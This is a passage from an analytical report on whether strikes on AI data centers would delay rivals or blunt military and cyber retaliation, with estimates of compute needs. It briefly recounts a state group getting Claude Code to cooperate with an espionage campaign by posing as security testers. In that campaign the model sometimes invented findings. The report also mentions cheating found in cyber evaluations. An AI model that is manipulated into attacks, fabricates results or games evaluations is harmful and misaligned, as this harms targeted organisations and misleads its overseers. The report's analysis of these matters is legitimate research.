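| 2 | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 4 | 0.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 8 | 0.2 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

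If the rival still needs eight times its present compute, most of the chips it will use do not exist yet, so the attacker should hit the plants that would make them. Destroying the plants comes too late if the rival already has nearly enough compute. But strong evidence that a project is dangerous will probably appear only when the project is close to success, so a government that struck while the plants still mattered would be starting a war based on a forecast that the project would become dangerous.

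Software progress shortens all these delays. If software efficiency tripled every year (an invented rate) while compute doubled, effective compute would grow sixfold. Losing 90% of its chips would then set a developer back 1.3 years instead of 3.3, and losing 99% would set it back 2.6 years instead of 6.6. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. The true delays would be somewhat longer than these calculated figures, because researchers who lose their chips run fewer experiments and improve the software more slowly. The study's three-year ceiling also depends on AI speeding up AI research. If that feedback is weak, developers will need more chips to reach the same milestone and strikes will delay them longer.

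### Pooling the surviving chips

The attacked government can also take chips from other users. In the model, it gives the leading laboratory 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of all later additions, and the laboratory uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike.

The result is less surprising if the leading laboratory had only a small part of the country's compute to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 15 percent. The author assumes that such a laboratory spends 37 percent of its compute on serving customers, which would leave about 9.5 percent of the national total for research. After a strike that destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, the government can give the laboratory nine-tenths of the remainder, or 9 percent of the original total, which is nearly as much as it had for research before.

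A weaker attack could even speed up the rival's AI research. If China blockaded Taiwan and the American government responded by pooling all installed chips, the leading laboratory in this example would have more than nine times its previous research compute.

Some evidence suggests that pooling could work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. An American government could therefore gain control of most chips by giving orders to these five companies.

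Using the surviving sites together would be harder. An attacker would start with the largest sites, so those left would tend to be smaller and farther apart, which would hamper training. Pooling their compute would also take it from businesses, and perhaps from armed forces, that need it to run finished models.

The comparison may understate the strike's effect. The study assumes that a country pools its chips only if it is attacked, but it also predicts that the fears that lead to strikes will lead to nationalization. If the government would have pooled its chips anyway, the laboratory in the example would have had 90 percent of national compute without the strike and 9 percent with it, which is again a tenfold loss.

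This matters especially for China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can come close to its American competitors. If China did this, it would have little compute left to pool after an attack, and its best chips would be easier to find.

### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

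The study counts several dozen targets, including data centers and the chip supply chain, and calls this a conservative estimate. A single target can require several attacks because it may have many data halls, factory buildings or grid connections.

In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories used data from Epoch AI to estimate the floor space of ten American data centers and one Chinese one. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

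| Site | Main companies | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cost (billions) | Estimated floor space (square feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, Amazon | 472,000 | 751 | $24.0 | 585,000 |
| New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 476,000 | 614 | $19.6 | 590,000 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | 437,000 | 506 | $13.8 | 541,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI, Oracle | 255,000 | 295 | $8.0 | 316,000 |
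| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 168,000 | 474 | $15.1 | 208,000 |

All 11 sites together cost about $143 billion and have an estimated 3.7 million square feet of floor, or about a third of a square kilometer. The floor-space figures are rough because Clancy and Naugle based them on the standard dimensions of H100 cabinets, while many sites use other chips. The table also describes the sites as of early 2026, when some were still growing. Even so, it shows that an attacker could destroy a lot of value in a very small area.

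Destroying most of a country's compute would be harder than destroying its large sites. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the world total at the time. If we assume for illustration that the United States had three-quarters of that total, destroying all 13 would have removed less than a quarter of American compute. By March 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 5.2 million of an estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or 26 percent, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. The rest was mostly at smaller sites that the database did not include.

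A few dozen strikes would therefore not have destroyed half of American compute in early 2026, let alone 90 percent, unless the unlisted sites were much larger than Epoch AI believes. The study's lower strike count assumes that companies will keep putting most new chips into ever larger clusters. That may happen, but the model calculates delays from an assumed percentage of compute destroyed and does not test whether an attacker could destroy that much.

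Unlike a strike on missiles, a strike on data centers can succeed even if it misses some of its targets. If 20 of 200 equal data centers survive, the attacker has still destroyed 90 percent of the compute. However, destroying the last few sites delays the victim more than destroying the first few. In a simple case where the surviving compute doubles each year, destroying half the chips sets the victim back one year, destroying 90 percent sets it back 3.3 years, and destroying 99 percent sets it back 6.6 years.

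### Compute as national power

Clancy and Naugle's larger aim is to describe how compute contributes to a country's power. They compare training to designing a new aircraft and inference to flying it, with data centers as the airfields. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects that covers chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled workers. A country can build up any of these, and its adversary can try to degrade them by physical attack, hacking, economic pressure or propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centers.

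In the diagram, growth stops at whichever resource runs short, and some resources take longer to expand than others. The delay study mostly leaves out this constraint. A country that received all its replacement chips on time could still have nowhere to use them if the attack had wrecked power stations or if new cooling systems took years to build. Attacks on electricity and water could therefore cause longer delays than the washout calculation implies. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagram into a simulation, so they cannot say how much longer.

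The paper's measure of "national power in agentic AI" is less useful for judging retaliation. It is based partly on a country's total computing capacity, so destroying half the country's chips halves that part of its power. A country could lose most of its power by this measure and still launch every missile it has, although the comparison with airfields makes the loss sound like disarmament.

### Two unequal attackers

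*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* rates an American attack on China as very difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States as almost infeasible. China would have to hit many more sites with a military that is less able to fight far from home. An attack would also damage China's own AI industry, which relies on legally imported and smuggled Nvidia chips made by TSMC. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China would fall even further behind.

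The United States, however, relies on chips made in Taiwan, within easy reach of China's forces. A Chinese strike on TSMC would avoid the American mainland and, if it came early enough, could cause a longer delay than a strike on data centers. China would also lose less from such a strike as its own chipmaking improved. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant quantities of its own chips in the early 2030s if American sanctions remain poorly enforced, or in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict.

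The United States would have fewer sites to hit than China would, and it would lose less of its own chip supply by destroying SMIC. China would also find it harder to rebuild, unless it could freely buy chips abroad.

### What a delay is worth

The study estimates how much time an attacker would gain from a strike, which is the main component of the attacker's benefit, B. It has no term for the victim's missiles, submarines, aircraft or cyber units. The author considers retaliation only when describing what China's leaders would have to believe before they attacked: that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence, that it would use it to disempower China, and that the consequences of American retaliation were acceptable.

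The missing term appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI. For comparison with a nuclear standoff, it gives the prize V that would just justify a first strike as

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from nuclear war, and π is the probability of neutralizing the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. With invented values of 5 for I and 100 for D, the prize must be worth about 17 if π is 0.9, but 950 if π is 0.1. An attacker who hits data centers doesn't need to neutralize the arsenal to gain a delay, so this formula does not apply directly. But neither does the attack reduce the damage the arsenal can do, and in the decision rule B has to cover q × C in full.

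In the first example of the decision rule, the expected loss from a strike that destroyed none of the victim's forces was 80 units. If the strike delays the victim by three years, each year of delay must be worth at least 27 units to the attacker to justify the strike. If pooling cuts the delay to six months, that figure rises to 160 units a year. The long target list also raises the expected loss, because a victim that has lost dozens of sites on its own territory is more likely to retaliate than one that has lost a single building.

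The time gained by a strike is more useful to some attackers than to others, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader in AI. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's advances spreading to it, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, so even a short halt could put it ahead. China has much less compute than the United States, and a strike would slow American research without stopping it, so China would probably need considerably more than a year to catch up.

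B would also rise if the attacker believed that losing the race meant losing everything. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a leader with an AGI it controls would completely dominate its rival, leaving it no credible second strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would bring that dominance. If they are right, B is smaller than many supporters of racing suppose. But an attacker who wrongly believed the loser would be dominated could still start a preventive war, which they list among the dangers of a race.

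The value of a strike also depends on how the attacker could use the time gained. A strike might be worthwhile if it led to an agreement with inspections. The study's author doubts that it would, since a state that had just been bombed would have good reason to move its research into hardened sites under military control and to develop the most dangerous capabilities first. Iraq reacted similarly to the raid on Osirak. The attacker could then keep striking, as in the maximal scenario, but it would risk retaliation each time.

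The bargain may look best to a nuclear-armed country with no AI industry. The author suggests that its leader might threaten both American and Chinese projects to gain time to negotiate. Only cross-domain retaliation could deter such a country.

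## AI in fielded forces and on dispersed servers

Destroying all of a country's large training clusters might delay its next AI models by years, but its armed forces would still have the models they had already installed. How much of this military AI still worked the next day would depend on where it ran. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains that a finished model can often run on small local hardware. Armed forces now run AI on weapons, on servers aboard ships and at headquarters, and in distant data centers.

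### On the weapon

Many Ukrainian attack drones are "first-person view" (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone before the drone reaches its target. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the usual remedy, last-mile targeting, in which the pilot selects an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying toward it after the link fails.

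One such system, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides a drone over its last 400 to 500 meters, according to RBC-Ukraine. Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that it is now standard on the Vyriy-10, one of the most common drones at the front. The Fourth Law's vision modules cost roughly $70 each. Its founder told The Kyiv Independent that they had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 percent to 80 percent, but this figure is preliminary and comes from the seller. Kate Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

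An FPV drone can finish an attack without a radio link, but it needs the link to begin one because the pilot still has to choose the target. The link runs to a pilot a few kilometers away, so losing a data center would not affect it.

Ukraine's long-range drones depend even less on outside help once in flight. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, they find their position by comparing the roads and rivers below with satellite images loaded before launch, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). They then guide themselves through the final approach. Someone has to obtain and prepare those images, perhaps using a data center, but images of the route to a refinery stay useful for a long time.

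Russia's V2U drone seems to need no communications link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us. They found no parts that would let an operator control the drone, but enough computing power for it to recognize objects and choose targets. Groups of V2Us appear to coordinate by recognizing markings on one another. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

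For all these weapons, the share of retaliation removed by a strike on data centers would be about zero on the first day.

### On ships and at headquarters

A ship can carry enough hardware to run a large language model, though a drone cannot. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the US Navy had used a Galleon, a portable data center made by the San Francisco company Armada, as an intelligence server aboard a warship. In July, the newspaper (2026) reported that a rival system, Anduril's Menace-I, had helped plan missions on Navy ships and prepare flight plans for the F-35 fighter. Amazon says it has deployed Outpost, its military cloud technology, to nearly every American combatant command.

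Speed is one reason for placing computers near the fighting. Tyler Sweatt, who runs a defense software company, told The Washington Times that his outpost in Afghanistan received sensors in 2006 to warn of approaching fighters. The data went to the United States for processing, and the warning arrived about a day and a half after the gunfight.

If a ship loses its link, its server can still run the models and search the data it already holds. The crew could analyze video from the ship's own drones, for example, but would not receive new satellite images or reports from other units. If a Galleon comes under attack, it can also send its data to another unit, provided the link is still up, and erase its own copy.

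As of July, only the military's higher levels had these systems, and much of the evidence for their usefulness comes from the companies that sell them. Eric Davis, a program manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, asked whether forces need so much computing power near the front, or whether their methods are inefficient.

### In distant data centers

The language models that help American commanders with planning and intelligence are more exposed. Jake Steckler, a former Army pilot now at the research group GovAI, told The Washington Times that the models in the Maven targeting system run "in a very central location". He thinks the military cannot rely on the cloud in places where an enemy can jam or cut communications.

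A unit that loses its link to Maven loses both the language models and the shared picture of the battlefield, while other units keep both. Destroying the data center would take the models away from every unit at once, unless the operator could restart them somewhere else. Whether the operator can do that depends on how much hardware a large model needs.

### What it takes to run a finished model

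Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because anyone can download it. The French company Mistral released the model's weights, also called parameters, on October 29, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model has about 1.05 trillion weights and uses only about 52 billion of them at each step, but the computer has to keep them all in memory because the model uses different weights for different passages of text.

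The memory needed, in bytes, is

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 8 bits per parameter, Large 4 needs 1,050 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits it should need 525 GB, but the actual file is about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). The difference probably comes from scaling factors and parameters that Mistral kept at higher precision.

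AI servers usually hold eight chips. The table shows how many servers one copy of the model would need with each of three generations of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Memory in an eight-chip server | Servers needed at 8 bits (1,050 GB) | Servers needed at 4 bits (610 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 2 | 1, with almost no room to spare |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 1, with little room to spare | 1 |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | 1 | 1 |

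Mistral's own instructions are consistent with this. All their examples use eight chips, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Lautier notes in *Mistral Large 4* that four B200s are enough for the 4-bit version.

A training cluster of 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 of these eight-chip servers, each able to run one copy of the model. If an attack destroyed 99.9 percent of the cluster, the remaining 100 chips could still run 12 copies. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on only 3,800 chips, which is still 475 times as many as one server holds.

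Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. It produced about 15 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, fast enough for one person reading the output. The 610 GB file would not fit in memory, so they must have used a more compressed version. Lautier points out that there is no public measure of how much such compression reduces quality.

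Large 4 is also weaker than the best closed models, but the same arithmetic applies to any model of its size. If a government had already copied its best military models to many bases, an attacker would have to destroy almost every suitable server to stop the government from using them at all.

### Why scale is easier to cut than access

Running hundreds of thousands of AI agents takes far more chips than running one copy of a model for a few analysts. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and each one needs a share of the chips the whole time it is running.

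NVIDIA claims that its GB200 systems can run Mistral Large 3, an older and smaller model, at more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt while giving each user 40 tokens a second. That would be enough for 125,000 users or agents per megawatt. NVIDIA also claims that this is up to ten times what the older H200 can do, so a megawatt of H200s might serve as few as 12,500. If an eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, it could serve 125.

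| Agents working at once | Power with GB200s | Power with H200s | H200 servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 kilowatts | 80 kilowatts | 8 |
| 10,000 | 80 kilowatts | 800 kilowatts | 80 |
| 100,000 | 800 kilowatts | 8 megawatts | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 megawatts | 80 megawatts | 8,000 |

The true requirements would probably be higher, because the GB200 figure is a manufacturer's best case and Large 4 does more computing per token than Large 3. Agents that work with long documents also take up more of the server's memory, so each server can run fewer of them.

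A thousand agents need eight servers, which a headquarters could hide in a basement or a few trucks. A million agents would need 64,000 H200s, about two-thirds as many chips as the training cluster in the earlier example, and their power use would be hard to conceal. A country with a million H200s could run more than 15 million agents. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of those chips, the country could still run about 156,000 agents, enough to give every senior commander a large AI staff.

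Such a strike would therefore do much more harm to a force that used AI in bulk, for instance to search every satellite image of a continent each hour, than to one that used it to help officers write plans. Few armed forces are known to use AI in bulk today.

### What gets worse with time

Even a model that survives on thousands of servers becomes less useful as the enemy adapts. New camouflage can confuse software that identifies vehicles, and new decoys can draw drones away from real targets. Drones with machine-learning software generally need people to adjust and retrain it for new or complex conditions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

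It is unclear how often this has to happen in Ukraine, because public accounts describe particular upgrades rather than a regular schedule. Some software lasts a long time. The Kyiv Independent wrote in 2025 that last-mile targeting had relied on fairly simple programs for over a year. But those programs followed a patch of pixels and could lose a vehicle that drove into shadow, so The Fourth Law developed software that recognizes the vehicle itself.

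A rough calculation shows how slowly the damage might build up. Take The Fourth Law's claim that its software raises the hit rate from 20 percent to 80 percent, and suppose that without retraining the added 60 points halve every six months (an invented rate). The hit rate would be

20 + 60 × 0.5^(t ÷ 6) percent after t months.

If the drones' hit rate started at 80 percent, it would still be above 78 percent after a week, a loss of about 2 percent of their striking power. The hit rate would fall to 50 percent after six months, a loss of 37.5 percent, and to 35 percent after a year, a loss of 56 percent. As with Germany's ball bearings, an attacker who relied on this decline for protection would first endure months of retaliation.

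The decline might not happen if the armed forces could retrain their models locally. Russia's Mushtra-E system does this for the software that recognizes objects in drone video. It collects images from a unit's own drones, checks them, retrains the model and installs the new version. The manufacturer, Kronshtadt, offers versions for airbases, field units and air force headquarters. According to CSIS, Kronshtadt promised far more than it delivered and was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025, so it is unclear how many units use Mushtra-E. But the method is plausible, because vision models are tiny compared with Large 4.

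Large language models are harder to update. Officers can give a model new documents, and minor adjustments take far fewer chips than the original training, but major improvements need a training cluster. Three weeks of additional training raised Large 4's score on one test of computer tasks from 28 percent to 41 percent. A country without clusters would miss such gains while a rival with intact clusters kept making them.

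A rival that lost its training clusters might still get new models from abroad. According to CSIS, Russia mostly adapts open-weight models from American, French and Chinese developers instead of training its own from scratch. Destroying every training cluster in Russia would not stop those developers from releasing better ones. Russia's drones also depend on foreign electronics. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian uncrewed systems, and American companies supplied 57 percent of the processors among them. A strike on data centers would not interrupt that supply, although one on foreign chip plants could.

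### When a data center becomes part of the retaliatory force

This could change if armed forces came to rely on centrally hosted AI. If a data center ran the AI used to select most of a force's targets, it would be part of that force's ability to retaliate, and destroying it would partly disarm the force.

Several American developments point that way. More than one branch of the military now requires its units to report through Maven, and in 2025 NATO signed a contract to use the system itself. At an Amazon event in Washington in 2026, companies demonstrated tools that would let one service member redirect fighter jets, rockets and drones from a single chat window. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* urges the Pentagon to adopt smaller staffs that use AI agents to cut planning from days to minutes.

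Smaller staffs could make the loss of a data center much worse. Suppose a force can find 1,000 targets a day with centrally hosted AI but has only enough aircraft and missiles to hit 400. It can strike only targets it can both find and hit, so it strikes 400 a day. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when the force loses the data center.

| Preparation | Targets found per day after the attack | Targets struck per day | Share of retaliation removed (d) |
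|---|---|---|---|
| Local servers with a smaller model | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Full human staff, no local AI | 200 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Staff cut by half, no local AI | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |

In the earlier game between two states with exposed data centers, a d of 0.25 was enough to give either state reason to strike first on the slightest suspicion. A force in either of the lower rows would be well past that threshold.

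The table covers only targets that someone has to find, such as mobile launchers and ships. A missile aimed at a refinery or airfield needs coordinates that planners may have stored years earlier. A nuclear power would also keep its nuclear weapons, so even a d of 0.75 for its air campaign would remove only a small part of the harm it could do.

Swarm control is less likely to rely on distant data centers, because jamming would cut the link to them. Some designs put the controlling computer on an aircraft instead. The Russian company Kronshtadt planned an uncrewed aircraft called Grom that would direct up to ten smaller drones from the air. Grom was still in development in 2024, and Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by CSIS could not confirm that Russia had used swarms of this kind. HiveMind, software from the American company Shield AI, runs aboard drones in Ukraine and on the US Air Force's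 experimental autonomous wingman aircraft.

Military planners also know that central systems are vulnerable. CSIS warns that China intends to disrupt American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks, and says people should be ready to take over if the networks fail. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends using AI in ways that support cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes sending data teams to the combatant commands to help them develop their own AI tools.

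China's direction is less clear. RAND researcher Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Breaking Defense (2024) that some Chinese military writings described how AI could help frontline commanders make decisions, but that it was too early to know whether China's leaders would accept this. If those leaders kept decisions at the top, Chinese forces might depend more on a few central sites.

An outsider would struggle to measure that dependence. Spies might learn that a data center handles targeting, but not whether each headquarters also keeps a copy of the model on its own server or whether its officers still practice working without the model. An attacker who assumed that neither was true could expect a high d and still face nearly full retaliation.

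## Striking compute to stop AI-enabled cyber operations

Cyber units are more likely to depend on data centers than missile crews or drone pilots are. Their weapons are programs, and if AI agents write and run thousands of these programs, the chips that run the agents are part of the units' ability to attack. Destroying those chips might then prevent some of the retaliation.

How much a strike on compute would prevent depends on what AI agents contribute to cyber operations. To do damage or steal secrets, hackers have to get into a network, move from one machine to others, and reach the data or equipment they want. Agents can now do much of the searching, testing and programming this takes, on many networks at once. People still choose the targets and decide when to act, and many operations start from a stolen password or access that someone gained months earlier. A strike on data centers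 would remove the agents, but the hackers would still have their stolen passwords and existing access.

### A Chinese campaign on an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude made for programming, and got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defenses.

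Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours breaking into a system, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

These shares measure effort, so they understate how much the campaign depended on people. The operators picked the targets and approved each escalation. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work. Afterward the group seems to have handed its access to other teams, which may not have needed AI to use it. Anthropic is the only source for the figures, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

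Bombing Chinese data centers would not have interrupted this campaign, because the operators were using a model from Anthropic, an American company, over the internet. Anthropic closed their accounts as it identified them over ten days, which gave China no reason to retaliate. The closures could not recover stolen data or remove the group from networks it had already entered, and the operators may have continued with another company's model.

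GTG-1002 is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war. Chinese units could not count on American companies to serve them in wartime, even unknowingly, and would probably turn to Chinese models. Those models might run in Chinese data centers, but the units could also run them on servers rented under false names in neutral countries, which an American strike could not easily reach.

### Access gained years earlier

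Another Chinese state-linked group, Volt Typhoon, has prepared for war in a way that needs very little compute. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, including some in Guam. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or conflict with the United States. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years, largely by using valid accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines.

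An operator with such access could disrupt systems from a laptop, using a connection, a working password and a plan for what to disrupt. The group did its difficult work before AI agents could have helped much. Even if the United States destroyed every AI data center in China, the first wave of cyber retaliation could still arrive within hours, at nearly full strength.

Attackers can lose access they prepared in advance. Defenders have been searching for Volt Typhoon since 2023, and they can expel it from a network without a military strike. Operators also tend to reveal their access when they use it. A second wave of attacks would therefore need new ways in, and finding them is the work that AI agents speed up most.

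### How far agents get in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents attack simulated networks. Its best-known simulation, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts.

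A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

Companies run all these models on servers they control. Open-weight models matter more for judging whether a strike would work, because anyone can download them and run them anywhere. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

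| Model | Open weights | Full attacks completed in ten attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | No | 3 | 22 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | No | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 1 | 17 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that test single skills. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

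AISI had also estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best can complete tasks 36 to 55 percent as long. A cyber unit that lost the best closed models and switched to open ones would become less capable, but its models would still be roughly as good as the best ones were half a year earlier.

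Real networks are harder to attack than these simulations, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gives the agent access to the network at the start. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents in more realistic conditions, found that they often missed hidden openings, performed unevenly from one run to the next, and attacked decoys meant to expose them. It concluded that they were not yet reliable attackers from start to finish. Cheating may also inflate some scores, since AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

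On the other hand, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have scored higher with more.

### How many servers a campaign needs

The token limits can be used to estimate how much hardware a campaign needs. In the earlier example of AI agents on H200 chips, one eight-chip server gave 125 agents 40 tokens a second each. That is 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day, enough for about four full attempts at The Last Ones. For a campaign against N targets, with k attempts at each, T tokens per attempt and D days to finish,

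servers needed = (N × k × T) ÷ (432 million × D).

The table assumes ten attempts at each target over ten days. The first column of results uses AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The others use ten and a hundred times as many, because defended networks may require more.

| Targets | Servers at 100 million tokens per attempt | Servers at 1 billion | Servers at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
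| 30 | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| 300 | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |

A campaign with as many targets as GTG-1002 would need about seven servers at AISI's limit. The number could be several times higher, because the throughput figure is based on a manufacturer's claims for a different model. It could also be lower, because the estimate treats every token as newly written text, and much of an agent's token count is text it rereads, which takes less computing.

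Prices provide a separate check on the hardware estimate. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Assuming an eight-chip server rents for $24 an hour, $85 pays for about three and a half hours and $46 for just under two, so the campaign against 30 targets would need three to five servers. Prices are an imperfect guide to hardware because they may include a profit or a subsidy, but the two methods give roughly similar results.

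A country with a million H200 chips has 125,000 such servers. If a strike destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining 1,250 could still attack about 5,400 targets in ten days if each attempt used AISI's limit on tokens, or about 54 if each took a hundred times as many. A strike could therefore rule out a very large campaign against well-defended networks, but probably not a smaller one against the most valuable targets.

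Human labor would limit a large campaign less than one might expect. In Anthropic's examples, the operator spent at most ten minutes approving the break-in and 20 minutes approving the theft of data. At half an hour per target, 3,000 targets would take 1,500 hours, which 19 people could complete in ten eight-hour days. Checking false findings would add to this, and so would disrupting a power grid, because someone has to understand how the grid works.

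Losing compute also does not reduce successful attacks proportionally. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens succeeds 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

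Suppose a unit using this model loses 90 percent of its servers. If it still uses the full 50 million tokens per target and attacks a tenth as many targets, it loses 90 percent of its successes. If it attacks all the targets with 5 million tokens each, its success rate falls from 30 percent to about 12 percent, so it loses only about 60 percent of its successes.

### What a strike would take away

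A strike would probably do the most harm to the search for new vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. This search can use almost any amount of compute, because each gain in success on hard tasks requires an exponentially larger token budget. But a cyber unit can stockpile the vulnerabilities it finds, so slowing the search would take time to weaken its attacks.

The formula for German stocks, S ÷ (u − p), can give a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a unit has 40 unused ways into enemy systems, uses ten a month, and loses another five a month as companies fix the flaws. Before the strike, its agents found 15 a month, which kept the stock constant. If the strike cuts that to two a month, the stock lasts 40 ÷ (15 − 2), or about three months. These numbers are invented, and defenders who knew an attack was coming would fix flaws faster.

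The share of cyber retaliation that a strike removes would therefore grow over time. Suppose the strike stops 90 percent of the victim's AI computing and the victim restarts half the lost work elsewhere. If only 5 percent of the first wave depends on AI computing, the strike removes about 2 percent of that wave, using the formula from the Gulf case, d = a × x × (1 − r). If 60 percent of the following months' operations depend on it, the strike removes 27 percent of them. Propaganda accounts and other cheap operations would recover faster, as Russian bot traffic apparently did when it moved to other hosts.

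A d of 0.27 would be enough to destabilize the earlier game between two states with exposed data centers, but it applies only to cyber retaliation. For a nuclear power with missiles and aircraft, cyberattacks might account for a tenth of the harm it could do, which would bring the overall d below 0.03. The 0.27 figure would matter much more for a state that had no other way to reach the attacker's territory. Even then, the strike would fall well short of the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre imagined, because the first wave would still arrive.

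An attacker would gain the most from striking data centers if it expected a long war, had already expelled the victim from its own networks, and knew that the victim kept few copies of its models elsewhere. If the victim still had access to the attacker's networks, the strike would invite retaliation through that access, which is the kind that bombing data centers does least to prevent.

### If only the largest models are good enough

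These estimates assume that widely copied models are good enough to carry out the cyber operations. The best models may soon be able to do things that no smaller model can, however long it runs. If their owner keeps them in a few data centers and a strike destroys those centers, the models on the surviving servers could not replace them.

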